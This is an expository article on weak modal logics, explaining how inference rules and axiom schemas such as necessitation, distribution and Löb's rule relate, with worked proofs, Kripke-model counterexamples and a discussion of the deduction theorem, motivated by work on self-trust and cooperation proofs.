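# Inference Rules and Axiom Schemas in Weak Modal Logics, and What Self-Trust and Cooperation Proofs Need

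## What are inference rules, axiom schemas and the modal box?

Modal logic studies expressions that qualify a whole sentence, such as "necessarily", "provably" and "Anna believes that". Logicians write such an expression as a box. If A stands for "it is raining", then □A can stand for "Anna believes that it is raining". Strictly speaking, modal logic covers only necessity and possibility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* also surveys closely related systems for obligation, time, knowledge and belief.

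Logicians usually formalize the idea that a reasoner's beliefs follow from one another in one of two ways. The first is a rule that whenever the system proves that A implies B, it also proves that believing A implies believing B. The second is an axiom, a statement inside the system, that if the reasoner believes that A implies B, and believes A, then it believes B. In the best-known modal logics, the usual presentations by rules and by axioms give the same theorems, but in weaker logics the choice matters. Some results about whether a reasoner can trust itself, or whether agents can cooperate by reasoning about each other, depend on it.

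The difference between an inference rule and an axiom is easy to miss. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong about cooperation between agents with uncertain beliefs, listed distribution as a rule of inference. A reader asked why, since the standard presentation makes it an axiom. Kumar was "pretty sure they're interchangeable", and the reader asked for a proof. No such proof exists for beliefs that only have to pass a probability threshold.

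### Systems, theorems and schemas

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. A computer must be able to check whether a given formula is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A theorem is the last line of a proof, and ⊢ A means that A is a theorem of the system under discussion.

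In the formulas, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then" and ↔ means "if and only if". The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ⊤ for a trivial truth. As usual in mathematics, A→B is false only when A is true and B is false. The sign ⊢ never occurs inside a formula, because it belongs to the language we use to talk about the system from outside.

The most familiar rule is modus ponens: from A and A→B, infer B. An axiom schema, by contrast, is a pattern that supplies infinitely many axioms at once, one for each way of filling in the letters. Wen (2020), in *Some Common Mistakes in the Teaching and Textbooks of Modal Logic*, sets out ordinary propositional logic with modus ponens and three schemas, two of which are

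- PC1: A→(B→A)
- PC2: (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C))

These two are enough to prove A→A, which is not itself an instance of either:

1. A→((A→A)→A), by PC1 with A→A in place of B.
2. (A→((A→A)→A))→((A→(A→A))→(A→A)), by PC2 with A→A in place of B and A in place of C.
3. (A→(A→A))→(A→A), by modus ponens from lines 1 and 2.
4. A→(A→A), by PC1 with A in place of B.
5. A→A, by modus ponens from lines 4 and 3.

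If the system also has the rule of necessitation, which puts a box in front of any theorem, □(A→A) may follow as line 6.

### Three readings of the box

Nothing so far fixes what the box means. Three readings matter for self-trust and cooperation.

On the provability reading, □A means that a particular mathematical theory proves A. This is the clearest of the three readings, because there is a definite fact about what a given theory proves.

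On the belief reading, □A means that a reasoner believes A. The logician Raymond Smullyan, quoted in Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), saw a "complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and mathematical systems that prove them. A theorem about what a system can prove about its own proofs therefore becomes a theorem about what a reasoner can believe about its own beliefs, provided that the beliefs obey the same principles as the proofs. The believer can also be a group. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads □x as a group verifying that everyone in it will cooperate. Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, calls □x belief, □x→x reliability (if the reasoner believes x, then x is true), and □(□x→x) trust, meaning belief in one's own reliability.

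On the probability reading, □A means that the reasoner gives A a probability of at least c, for some fixed threshold c such as 0.9. Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, requires a probability strictly above c, which matters only when the probability is exactly c. The formal principles do not depend on what probability is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* describes modal probability logics as neutral on that question. The trouble with distribution is easiest to see on this reading, because A and A→B can each have probability 0.9 while B has only 0.8.

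The principles below recur under all three readings. The last column puts each of them in terms of belief.

| Name | Kind | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nec (necessitation) | rule | if ⊢ A then ⊢ □A | the reasoner believes every theorem |
| RE | rule | if ⊢ A↔B then ⊢ □A↔□B | if A and B are provably equivalent, the reasoner believes both or neither |
| RM (monotonicity) | rule | if ⊢ A→B then ⊢ □A→□B | if A provably implies B, a reasoner who believes A believes B |
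| K (distribution) | axiom | □(A→B)→(□A→□B) | a reasoner who believes A→B and believes A also believes B |
| C | axiom | □A∧□B→□(A∧B) | a reasoner who believes A and believes B believes "A and B" |
| 4 (introspection) | axiom | □A→□□A | a reasoner who believes A believes that it believes A |
| P | axiom | ¬□⊥ | the reasoner does not believe a contradiction |
| D | axiom | ¬(□A∧□¬A) | the reasoner never believes both A and ¬A |
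| T (reflection) | axiom | □A→A | whatever the reasoner believes is true |

Names vary between authors. Demski calls RM "weak distributivity", and some books call the schema T "M". K is also the name of the logic obtained by adding Nec and the axiom K to propositional logic. A modal logic is normal if it has both principles and non-normal otherwise. P and D are also distinct, because a reasoner could believe both A and ¬A without ever combining them, which would violate D but not P.

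### Why "if ⊢ A then ⊢ B" is not "⊢ A→B"

Suppose Anna believes every theorem of logic. Then she believes that it is either raining in Lima or not raining in Lima. If it is in fact raining there but Anna hasn't checked, we can't infer whether she believes that it is, because Nec applies only to theorems.

The matching axiom, A→□A, is far stronger, because it would make Anna believe every truth. Since either A or ¬A is true for any A, she would have the right answer to every question. The rule requires her to believe every theorem, but not every truth.

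Wen makes the same point about necessity, noting that we should not infer from the fact that it is raining today that it is necessarily raining today. The explanation uses possible worlds, which are complete alternative ways for things to be. Modus ponens preserves truth at each world, so it is safe to use on anything true there. Necessitation is guaranteed to preserve truth only when its premise is true at every world of a model, so careful logicians apply it to theorems and not to temporary assumptions.

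If a system has modus ponens and proves A→B, then it also proves B whenever it proves A, so the axiom form always gives the rule form. The converse can fail, because a system can have the rule that infers B from A without proving A→B.

Distribution is easier to misunderstand, because saying that one belief follows from another leaves open what must connect them. Suppose Anna believes it is Monday, and the museum is closed on Mondays. Must she believe that the museum is closed?

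- By RM she must only if logic alone guarantees that a Monday is a day on which the museum is closed. It does not, so RM leaves her free.
- By K she must if she believes that the museum is closed on Mondays.
- By the schema (A→B)→(□A→□B) she must even if she has never heard of the museum's opening hours, merely because the conditional is true.

The last of these, (A→B)→(□A→□B), is too strong for an ordinary believer. Kumar proposed it as an axiom version of RM in reply to the reader's question, and flagged the reply as rough. Replacing the rule's "if … then" with an arrow makes it stronger. When A is ⊤, the conditional ⊤→B is equivalent to B, and □⊤ is a theorem by Nec, so the schema reduces to B→□B and Anna is omniscient again.

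### How arithmetic can talk about proofs

Formulas such as □□A are easy to understand as Anna's beliefs about her own beliefs. On the provability reading, they make sense only if a theory of whole numbers can contain statements about its own proofs, and it is less obvious how it could.

The standard example is Peano Arithmetic. It has axioms governing zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and it also has the induction schema: if zero has a property, and the next number has it whenever a given number does, then all numbers have it. The schema gives one axiom for each property that a formula of the language can express.

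Kurt Gödel gave every formula a code number. In one common scheme, each symbol gets a number, and these numbers are used in order as the exponents of successive primes. If the symbol 0 has number 1 and the symbol = has number 2, then the formula 0=0 has the code 2¹×3²×5¹, which is 90. Factoring 90 gives the formula back. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can have a code number too, and "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" becomes a relation between numbers. A computer can check whether the relation holds for any two given numbers, and Peano Arithmetic can prove or disprove each such case.

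The provability predicate Prov(y) abbreviates "there is a number x that codes a proof of the formula with code y". On the provability reading, □A is shorthand for Prov applied to the code of A. If A has a proof, Peano Arithmetic can verify that a specific number codes it, and so it proves □A. But if A has no proof, there is no such number to check, and Peano Arithmetic may be unable to prove ¬□A.

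Coding also gives self-reference. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence S such that ⊢ S↔F(code of S). The construction is short:

1. Let sub(n) be the code of the formula that results from taking the formula with code n and writing the numeral for n in place of its variable. This substitution is purely mechanical, so arithmetic can express it.
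2. Let H(x) be the formula F(sub(x)), and let h be its code.
3. Let S be H(h), that is, F(sub(h)).
4. By the definition of sub, the number sub(h) is the code of H(h), which is S. So S is provably equivalent to F(code of S).

When F is "is not provable", the lemma gives Gödel's sentence G, for which ⊢ G↔¬□G. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against relying on the common gloss of G as "I am not provable", because the lemma shows only that the two sides provably have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing. The proofs use only this equivalence. If □ is read as belief, the same formula describes a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe it.

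If the theory proved G, it would prove □G by Nec and ¬□G by the equivalence, so a consistent theory does not prove G. G also shows that A→□A fails for provability, just as it does for Anna. If Peano Arithmetic proved G→□G, it would prove ¬G, because it already proves G→¬□G, and hence it would prove □G. But □G is false, because G has no proof, so a theory whose theorems are all true of the numbers does not prove G→□G.

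### The derivability conditions

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, needs more than the bare existence of a provability predicate. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939, with a rather awkward list of conditions on the predicate. Martin Löb tidied them up in 1955. In the numbering of Kogure and Kurahashi (2025), in *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements*, the Hilbert–Bernays–Löb derivability conditions are:

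- D1: if ⊢ A then ⊢ □A.
- D2: ⊢ □(A→B)→(□A→□B).
- D3: ⊢ □A→□□A.

For provability, D1 is the rule Nec, and D2 and D3 are the axiom schemas K and 4. (Some authors swap the labels D2 and D3.) Together they also yield Löb's theorem, by which a theory that proves □A→A already proves A.

D2 holds for the ordinary predicate because a proof of A→B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B once B is added as the last line, by modus ponens, and Peano Arithmetic proves that this always works. D3 comes from carrying out the argument for D1 inside the theory. It is A→□A with □A in place of A, so the axiom form of necessitation, which does not hold for all sentences, holds for sentences stating that something is provable.

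D1 also differs from D2 and D3 in that it follows from the definition of a provability predicate. Kogure and Kurahashi define a provability predicate for a theory as any formula that Peano Arithmetic proves of exactly the theorems of that theory. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser devised a predicate under which A is provable when there is a proof of A and no proof of ¬A with a smaller code. For a consistent theory, it picks out the same theorems as the ordinary predicate. But the theory can prove ¬□⊥ when the box stands for Rosser's predicate. D1, D2 and D3 together would rule this out, so at least one of D2 and D3 must fail. Logicians have since constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy D2, and D3 fails for those.

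## Why can rules and axioms be exchanged in normal modal logics?

The logic K adds only Nec and the axiom K to propositional logic. It also has many other presentations, some with more rules and fewer axioms, some the other way round. Goré, Heinle and Heuerding, in *Relations between Propositional Normal Modal Logics*, call the modal literature "notorious for multiple axiomatizations of the same logic". The proofs that these presentations are equivalent are short, and they show which principles are needed to exchange rules and axioms.

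### Three presentations of the logic K

Take propositional logic with modus ponens, and add any one of the following:

- the rule Nec and the axiom K;
- the axiom □⊤, the rule RM and the axiom C;
- the rule RK: if ⊢ (A₁∧…∧Aₙ)→B, then ⊢ (□A₁∧…∧□Aₙ)→□B, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

When n is 0, there is nothing to the left of the arrow, so RK reduces to Nec. In terms of belief, RK means that a reasoner believes whatever follows logically from finitely many of its beliefs.

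Two presentations are interchangeable if they have the same theorems. To prove this, it is enough to derive the axioms of each in the other and show that the rules of each also hold in the other. Any proof in one presentation then translates into a proof in the other. We can prove three presentations equivalent in a cycle, by deriving RK from Nec and K, then □⊤, RM and C from RK, and finally Nec and K from □⊤, RM and C. The derivations follow *Systems of modal logic* (Sergot 2008), lecture notes based on Brian Chellas's 1980 textbook. "PL" marks a step of propositional logic.

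**From Nec and K to RK.** The case n = 0 is Nec itself. The case n = 1 is RM:

1. ⊢ A→B, the premise of the rule.
2. ⊢ □(A→B), by Nec from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(A→B)→(□A→□B), by K.
4. ⊢ □A→□B, by modus ponens from lines 2 and 3.

For larger n, suppose that RK already holds for n formulas. It then holds for n+1:

1. ⊢ (A₁∧…∧Aₙ∧Aₙ₊₁)→B, the premise of the rule.
2. ⊢ (A₁∧…∧Aₙ)→(Aₙ₊₁→B), by PL from line 1.
3. ⊢ (□A₁∧…∧□Aₙ)→□(Aₙ₊₁→B), by RK for n formulas.
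4. ⊢ □(Aₙ₊₁→B)→(□Aₙ₊₁→□B), by K.
5. ⊢ (□A₁∧…∧□Aₙ∧□Aₙ₊₁)→□B, by PL from lines 3 and 4.

Nec applies only to theorems, so the premise in line 1 must be a theorem. Bentzen (2019) includes this restriction in the definition of Nec in *A Henkin-style completeness proof for the modal logic S5*, a computer-checked proof about a stronger normal logic.

RK yields □⊤, RM and C. Since ⊤ is a theorem, RK with n = 0 gives □⊤. RK with n = 1 is RM. Applying RK with n = 2 to the tautology (A∧B)→(A∧B) gives C, which is (□A∧□B)→□(A∧B). Without RK, deriving C from Nec and K takes ten lines in the Open Logic Project's open textbook *Normal modal logic* (2026).

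**From □⊤, RM and C back to Nec and K.** The axiom K comes from RM and C:

1. ⊢ ((A→B)∧A)→B, by PL.
2. ⊢ □((A→B)∧A)→□B, by RM from line 1.
3. ⊢ (□(A→B)∧□A)→□((A→B)∧A), by C.
4. ⊢ (□(A→B)∧□A)→□B, by PL from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(A→B)→(□A→□B), by PL from line 4.

C first puts the two beliefs together into one, and RM then draws the conclusion from it. Nec comes from □⊤ and RM:

1. ⊢ A, the premise of the rule.
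2. ⊢ ⊤→A, by PL from line 1.
3. ⊢ □⊤→□A, by RM from line 2.
4. ⊢ □A, by modus ponens from line 3 and the axiom □⊤.

This completes the proof that, in a logic with Nec, the axiom K is equivalent to RM and C together. It also settles the question from the LessWrong discussion of whether distribution as a rule and distribution as an axiom are interchangeable. RM can replace K if the logic has C, but is otherwise too weak.

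### Where RE comes in

No derivation so far cites RE, because it follows from RM. If ⊢ A↔B, then applying RM to A→B and to B→A gives □A↔□B. RE becomes important when we try to replace the rules themselves with axioms.

Suppose we want the axiom □⊤ instead of Nec, but have only RE and not RM:

1. ⊢ A, the premise of the rule.
2. ⊢ ⊤↔A, by PL from line 1.
3. ⊢ □⊤↔□A, **by RE** from line 2.
4. ⊢ □A, by PL from line 3 and the axiom □⊤.

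Similarly, the axiom □(A∧B)→□A can take the place of RM. RM gives this axiom at once, since (A∧B)→A is a tautology. The other direction needs RE:

1. ⊢ A→B, the premise of the rule.
2. ⊢ A↔(B∧A), by PL from line 1.
3. ⊢ □A↔□(B∧A), **by RE** from line 2.
4. ⊢ □(B∧A)→□B, by the axiom with its letters swapped.
5. ⊢ □A→□B, by PL from lines 3 and 4.

Without RE, the two axioms do not yield the rules Nec and RM. A counterexample is a reasoner who believes only the formula ⊤, and not even a rewording of it. Both axioms hold for this reasoner, because it believes ⊤ and believes no conjunctions, so □(A∧B)→□A is always true. But Nec fails because the reasoner does not believe the theorem p→p, and RM fails because ⊤ implies ⊤∨p and the reasoner believes ⊤ but not ⊤∨p.

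The rule RE and the three axioms □⊤, □(A∧B)→□A and C give a fourth presentation of the logic K. Sergot likes this one best. It separates the principles so that we can drop them one at a time.

However, the order in which one drops them matters. *Neighborhood Semantics for Modal Logic* (Pacuit, 2007) mistakenly states that RE with the axiom K is equivalent to RE with C and □(A∧B)→□A, even without □⊤. A counterexample is a reasoner who believes that it is raining, in every logically equivalent wording, and nothing else. RE holds. K also holds, because "it is raining" is never equivalent to a conditional that starts with "if it is raining", so the reasoner never believes both A and A→B. But the reasoner does not believe that it is raining or snowing, so RM fails. Adding □⊤ removes the problem, and Pacuit's main result, that all four principles together give the logic K, is correct.

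RE can also be lost unnoticed when ◇ ("possibly") is primitive, □A abbreviates ¬◇¬A, and Nec and the axiom K are kept as they are. Humberstone (2004), in *Yet Another “Choice of Primitives” Warning*, proved that ◇p→◇¬¬p, a theorem of the logic K, is then no longer derivable. The countermodel has two worlds, u and v. Negation works as usual at u, but no negated formula is true at v. A formula counts as valid if it is true at ordinary worlds like u, and ◇A is true if A is true at either world. Let p be true only at v. Then ◇p is true. But ¬¬p is false at u because p is false there, and false at v because all negations are false there, so ◇¬¬p is false.

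When ◇ is the basic operator and □ abbreviates ¬◇¬, Nec and K give RE for □, but this means only that ◇¬A and ◇¬B are equivalent when A and B are. It does not let us replace A with B directly after ◇. Humberstone found the mistaken assumption that it does in Thomason's celebrated paper on the logic of time, and Wen found it in a textbook on weak modal logics. Adding ◇A↔◇¬¬A as an axiom fixes the problem, which does not arise if □ is the basic operator.

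### The reason in terms of possible worlds

The derivations prove that the presentations are equivalent, but Saul Kripke's models make it obvious why a belief operator should satisfy all these principles at once. A Kripke model consists of a set of possible worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds are accessible from which, and a list of the basic sentences true at each world. The formula □A is true at a world w if A is true at every world accessible from w. On the belief reading, the accessible worlds are the ones the reasoner has not ruled out.

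Suppose Anna believes that it rained last night but has no opinion on whether the street is still wet. It rained in every accessible world, but the street is wet in some of them and dry in others. She believes that it rained because that is true in all of them, but she believes neither that the street is wet nor that it is dry, because each is true in only some.

Pacuit describes the general pattern with sets. Identify each proposition with the set of worlds where it is true, and let R(w) be the set of worlds accessible from w. The reasoner believes A at w exactly when R(w) lies inside the set for A. Most of the principles can now be read off:

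- The set for ⊤ contains every world, so R(w) lies inside it. This gives □⊤.
- If A→B is true at every world, the set for A lies inside the set for B. Whenever R(w) lies inside the first, it lies inside the second. This gives RM.
- If R(w) lies inside the set for A and inside the set for B, it lies inside their overlap, which is the set for A∧B. This gives C.

RE holds because equivalent formulas are true at the same set of worlds. The believed propositions are closed under logical consequence and conjunction because a single set, R(w), determines all of them. Beliefs that only have to pass a probability threshold are generally not determined by such a set.

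The theorems of the logic K are exactly the formulas true at every world of every Kripke model. A second way to prove that two presentations are interchangeable, which Sergot also describes, is therefore to show that both prove exactly the formulas valid in the same models.

The logic needs slightly less than a single set R(w). Suppose a reasoner believes exactly what is true of all sufficiently small positive values of some quantity x. It then believes that x is positive and, for every positive number, that x is smaller than that number. Any finite number of its beliefs can be true together, but no value of x makes all of them true. No Kripke model fits this reasoner, because R(w) would have to be empty, and the reasoner would then believe every contradiction. Its beliefs still satisfy □⊤, RM and C, so every theorem of the logic K holds for it. The logic requires closure only under finite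 conjunctions, because no formula is infinitely long. *Classical systems* (Sergot, 2007) gives a similar example with the real numbers.

### Why P and D coincide

The consistency axioms P, ¬□⊥, and D, ¬(□A∧□¬A), are also equivalent in normal logics but not in all weaker ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normal modal logic* writes ¬□⊥ under the name D, which makes no difference in a normal logic.

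D gives P as follows:

1. ⊢ ¬(□⊥∧□¬⊥), by D with ⊥ in place of A.
2. ⊢ ¬⊥, by PL.
3. ⊢ □¬⊥, by Nec from line 2.
4. ⊢ ¬□⊥, by PL from lines 1 and 3.

The proof that P gives D needs more:

1. ⊢ (□A∧□¬A)→□(A∧¬A), by C.
2. ⊢ (A∧¬A)↔⊥, by PL.
3. ⊢ □(A∧¬A)↔□⊥, **by RE** from line 2.
4. ⊢ ¬(□A∧□¬A), by PL from lines 1 and 3 and the axiom P.

So Nec is enough to derive P from D, while deriving D from P uses both C and RE. Kogure and Kurahashi split the second derivation into two steps using the Rosser rule: if ⊢ ¬A, then ⊢ ¬□A. In terms of belief, the reasoner believes nothing that is refutable in the system. P and RE give this rule, because a refutable A is equivalent to ⊥, which the reasoner does not believe. The Rosser rule and C then give D. The reasoner does not believe A∧¬A, since it is refutable, so by C the reasoner cannot believe both A and ¬A.

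In Kripke models, P and D both amount to the condition that every world has at least one world accessible from it. If no world were accessible from w, every formula would be vacuously true at all accessible worlds, so the reasoner would believe everything at w, including ⊥.

### Same theorems, different implications

The presentations above still have the same theorems after we add the same axioms or rules to both, because the derivations between them work for any theorems. For instance, we get the logic S4 whether we add T and 4 to Nec and K or to □⊤, RM and C. Other presentations that have the same theorems may stop agreeing after such an addition.

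Wen describes a less robust presentation of the logic K. Its only rule is modus ponens, and its axioms are the usual ones plus every formula formed by putting boxes in front of them. Nec still holds for all theorems. If A is an axiom, □A is also an axiom. If A follows from B and B→A by modus ponens, and □B and □(B→A) are already theorems, then □A follows by axiom K. But if we add the sentence p, "it is raining in Lima", as an extra axiom, the presentation with Nec proves □p and Wen's does not, because □p has not been added as an axiom.

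Even when rules and axioms can be exchanged, a logic that has a rule need not prove the implication from the rule's premise to its conclusion. Normal logics have RM, but they do not in general prove (A→B)→(□A→□B), the schema that was too strong for Anna. Consider a world w from which only one world, v, is accessible. Let A be false at w and true at v, and let B be false at both. Then A→B is true at w because A is false there. □A is also true at w, but □B is false, so the schema fails at w.

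The axiom K is still true at w in this example because A→B is false at v, which makes K's antecedent, □(A→B), false at w. For belief in A to imply belief in B, A→B has to be true at the accessible worlds, whether or not it is true at w.

The difference is greater for the Rosser rule, which every normal logic with D has. The corresponding implication, ¬A→¬□A, is the contrapositive of T, □A→A. The rule keeps Anna from believing anything whose negation is provable, but the implication would keep her from believing anything false, such as that it is raining in Lima on a dry day.

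## When does a rule hold although the matching axiom does not?

Anna believes every theorem of logic but has no belief about whether it is raining in Lima, so her beliefs obey the rule Nec and violate the axiom A→□A. A well-known fallacious argument derives the axiom from the rule using the deduction theorem. By this theorem of propositional logic, if we can derive B from the assumption A, we can also prove A→B without that assumption. The argument assumes A, applies Nec to get □A, and concludes A→□A by the deduction theorem.

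The conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong. Logicians have disagreed about which.

### The dispute over the deduction theorem

*Does the deduction theorem fail for modal logic?* (Hakli and Negri, 2010) collects conflicting answers to the question in its title. Chellas (1980) says in his textbook that the theorem holds and leaves the proof as an exercise, while Smorynski (1984), Fagin and colleagues (1995), and Chagrov and Zakharyaschev (1997) say it fails.

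Fagin and colleagues argue in the most detail that the deduction theorem fails. They define a derivation of B from A as a list of formulas ending in B, where each line is an axiom, is A itself, or follows from earlier lines by a rule. The two-line list "A, □A" is therefore a derivation of □A from A, but A→□A is not a theorem, as the deduction theorem would require.

Hakli and Negri accept this reasoning but object to the definition. In a system without assumptions, every line of a proof is a theorem, so "from A infer □A" applies only to theorems. If assumptions can also be lines, the same wording lets us assume that it is raining and infer that Anna believes it. They therefore allow Nec only on lines that depend on no assumptions. First-order logic has a similar restriction. We may conclude that everything is F if we can prove F(x) without assuming anything about x, but not if we have merely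 assumed F(x).

With the restriction in place, the usual proof of the deduction theorem works. It goes through the derivation line by line and shows that, for each line B, A→B can be derived without assuming A. If □C comes from C by Nec, then C is a theorem, so □C is too, and A→□C follows by propositional logic.

Without the restriction, C may depend on A. We then have A→C, which Nec and K turn into □A→□C, but we need A→□C, without the box on A. Chagrov and Zakharyaschev's version of the theorem includes the extra boxes. If a derivation of B from A applies Nec m times to formulas that depend on A, then the logic proves that A, □A, □□A and so on, up to m boxes, together imply B.

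In Bentzen's computer-checked proof, the restricted and unrestricted versions of Nec differ by one symbol, which specifies whether the premise must be provable without assumptions.

Basin and colleagues gave another argument in 1998 that the deduction theorem fails. They read the theorem as the claim that if the validity of A guarantees the validity of B, then A→B is valid. This claim is false even without boxes. Let A and B be the letters p and q. Since p is not a theorem, "if ⊢ p then ⊢ q" is trivially true, but p→q is not a theorem. The deduction theorem requires a derivation of B from A, which is a stronger condition than B being a theorem if A is.

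Philosophers have made the same mistake about truth. In 1987 Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard introduced FS, a theory with a truth predicate T and the rule "if ⊢ A then ⊢ T(A)". The rule lets us extend a proof of A to a proof of T(A), but it does not let us infer T(A) from the assumption A. Cobreros, Egré, Ripley and van Rooij later wrote that FS must give up the deduction theorem, since otherwise the rule would yield A→T(A) and trivialize the theory. In response, the M-Phi blog post *Does FS Violate the Deduction Theorem?* (2013) argues that FS has the deduction theorem and still does not prove A→T(A).

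### Truth at one world and truth at every world

Kripke models make sense of both sides. "B follows from A" can mean two things:

- B is a **local consequence** of A if B is true at every world, in every model, at which A is true.
- B is a **global consequence** of A if B is true at every world of every model in which A is true at every world.

□A is a global consequence of A, because if A is true at every world of a model, it is true at every world accessible from any given world. It is not a local consequence, because A can be true at w and false at a world accessible from w. So Fagin and colleagues' derivations match global consequence, and Hakli and Negri's match local consequence.

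Local consequence implies global consequence. The two coincide when there are no premises, so both give the same theorems. They also coincide when neither the premises nor the conclusion contains a box. Wen (2019), in *Modal Logic via Global Consequence*, suggests that this is why we don't distinguish them in reasoning without modal operators. In general, B is a global consequence of A exactly when it is a local consequence of the infinitely many premises A, □A, □□A and so on. In models where accessibility is transitive, meaning that any world accessible in two steps is also accessible in one, the premises A and □A are enough.

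*Ruitenburg's Theorem Mechanized and Contextualized* (2024) notes that local consequence has the deduction theorem but does not let us replace equivalent formulas with each other under assumptions, while global consequence allows this replacement but lacks the deduction theorem. For example, suppose it is raining in Lima and the museum is closed. "It is raining" and "the museum is closed" are then equivalent at the actual world, but Anna may believe one and not the other. If they were equivalent at every world, she would believe both or neither.

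Global consequence in the logic K still has Chagrov and Zakharyaschev's version of the deduction theorem, with extra boxes. Some weaker logics don't have even that. In *Deduction Theorem in Congruential Modal Logics*, Krawczyk (2023) proved that the global consequence relation of E, the logic whose only modal principle is RE, has as many extensions without a deduction theorem as there are real numbers. These extensions lack even a version in which the formula linking A to B may vary from case to case.

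Hakli and Negri argue for local consequence by saying that deduction should preserve truth. Their argument is convincing for premises such as "it is raining", but we sometimes want other kinds of premises.

### Which premises may Nec apply to?

In the 2007 *Handbook of Modal Logic*, Melvin Fitting distinguishes global premises, to which Nec applies, from local premises, to which it does not. For example, if we strengthen K by adding every instance of T, □A→A, we mean these instances as logical truths, so Nec should apply to them. Nec should not apply if we add a premise such as "it is raining".

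A derivation then has two parts. The first applies modus ponens and Nec to axioms and global premises. The second adds the local premises and allows only modus ponens. The ordinary deduction theorem holds for local premises, so if B follows once we add A as a local premise, then A→B follows without that premise.

For beliefs, a natural reading is that global premises are those the reasoner accepts, while local premises are facts it may have missed. *Knowing the Model* (2016) gives an example with two agents. If we assume that agent 1 knows m, we can derive m, since knowledge implies truth, but we cannot conclude that agent 2 knows m. Nec must therefore not apply to m, even though we derived it, because the derivation rests on an assumption that agent 2 may not know to be true.

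Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, uses the same division to make paradoxical systems consistent.

### Derivable and admissible rules

A rule can hold because it is derivable, meaning that we can derive its conclusion if we treat its premises as extra axioms. For example, RM is derivable from Nec and K. The derivation starts from A→B and uses nothing else about A or B, so it still works whatever axioms we add.

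*Circular Proofs for Gödel-Löb Logic* (2014) defines a rule as admissible if "the conclusion is provable whenever all premises are provable". Every derivable rule is admissible, but a rule can be admissible simply because the system is too weak to prove its premises.

In K, the rule "if ⊢ ¬□A then ⊢ ⊥" is admissible only because its premise is never provable. At a world from which no world is accessible, □A is true for every A, so K proves no formula of the form ¬□A. If we add the axiom P (¬□⊥), the premise becomes provable for A = ⊥. K with P still does not prove ⊥, so the rule is no longer admissible.

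Nec is admissible but not derivable in the presentation of K whose only rule is modus ponens, which is why it failed there once we added "it is raining in Lima" as an axiom. Two presentations with the same theorems therefore have the same admissible rules but may have different derivable ones.

In the usual presentation of K, where Nec is a rule, Kripke models allow an exact comparison between the rule and its axiom form. The three conditions differ only in where "every world" and "every model" appear.

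| Connection between A and B | Condition on Kripke models | Example in the logic K |
|---|---|---|
| ⊢ A→B | at every world of every model, if A is true there, so is B | from □(A∧B) to □A |
| B is derivable from A | in every model, if A is true at every world, so is B | from A to □A (Nec) |
| the rule from A to B is admissible | if A is true at every world of every model, so is B | from □A→A to A (Löb's rule) |

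### Löb's rule and Löb's axiom

Löb's rule allows us to infer ⊢ A from ⊢ □A→A. For a provability predicate this is Löb's theorem, and the usual proof constructs a self-referential sentence. The logic K has no self-reference, but the rule is admissible there too.

The proof uses the completeness of K for finite trees, which means that any formula K does not prove is false at some world of a model whose worlds form a finite tree, where each world's children are the worlds accessible from it. To get such a tree from an arbitrary countermodel, we treat each path as a separate world, cut the paths off at the formula's depth of nested boxes, and keep only finitely many branches. Suppose K proves □A→A. Then □A→A is true at every world of every finite tree.

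1. No world is accessible from a leaf, so □A is vacuously true there. Hence A is true there.
2. If A is true at all the worlds accessible from w, then □A is true at w. Hence A is true at w.
3. Working back from the leaves, we find that A is true at every world, up to the root.

This works for every finite tree, so K proves A.

However, Löb's rule is not derivable in K. Take a single world that is accessible from itself, and let p be false there. Then □p is false, so □p→p is true throughout the model, but p is not. The rule also fails in K with T. That logic is consistent and proves □A→A for every A, so adding Löb's rule would make it prove everything.

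It is not obvious which axiom corresponds to the rule. If we simply replace "if … then" with an arrow, we get (□A→A)→A. This fails whenever A is false and the reasoner does not believe it, because □A→A is then true. The schema therefore holds only for a reasoner who believes every falsehood. Löb's axiom has a box on each side instead:

□(□A→A)→□A

In terms of belief, if the reasoner believes that it is reliable about A, then it believes A.

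K does not prove Löb's axiom either. Consider three worlds w, v and u, where only v is accessible from w, only u from v, and none from u. Let p be false at all three. At v, □p is false because p is false at u, so □p→p is true at v. Since v is the only world accessible from w, □(□p→p) is true at w. But □p is false at w because p is false at v, so Löb's axiom fails at w.

Löb's rule still holds in this example because it requires □p→p to be true everywhere, and □p→p is false at u, where □p is vacuously true and p is false. At w, the axiom's antecedent, □(□p→p), requires □p→p to be true only at v. If u were also accessible from w, the antecedent would be false at w and the counterexample would disappear.

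The logic K4 is K with axiom 4, □A→□□A. Its theorems are exactly the formulas true in all transitive models, as *Intuitionistic Gödel-Löb logic, à la Simpson* (2023) recalls. Let R stand for □A→A, and let L stand for Löb's axiom, □R→□A. If we add Löb's rule to K4, we can derive L by applying the rule to L itself.

1. ⊢ □L→(□□R→□□A), by K.
2. ⊢ □R→□□R, by 4.
3. ⊢ □R→(□□A→□A), by K, since R is □A→A.
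4. ⊢ □L→(□R→□A), by PL from lines 1, 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ L, by Löb's rule, since line 4 is □L→L.

The first four lines do not use Löb's rule, so K4 already proves □L→L. But K4 does not always prove L. In a model whose only world is accessible from itself, accessibility is transitive, and if p is false there, □(□p→p) is true and □p is false, so L is false. Löb's rule is therefore admissible in K but not in K4. Adding the rule to K4 gives a stronger logic, GL, named after Gödel and Löb.

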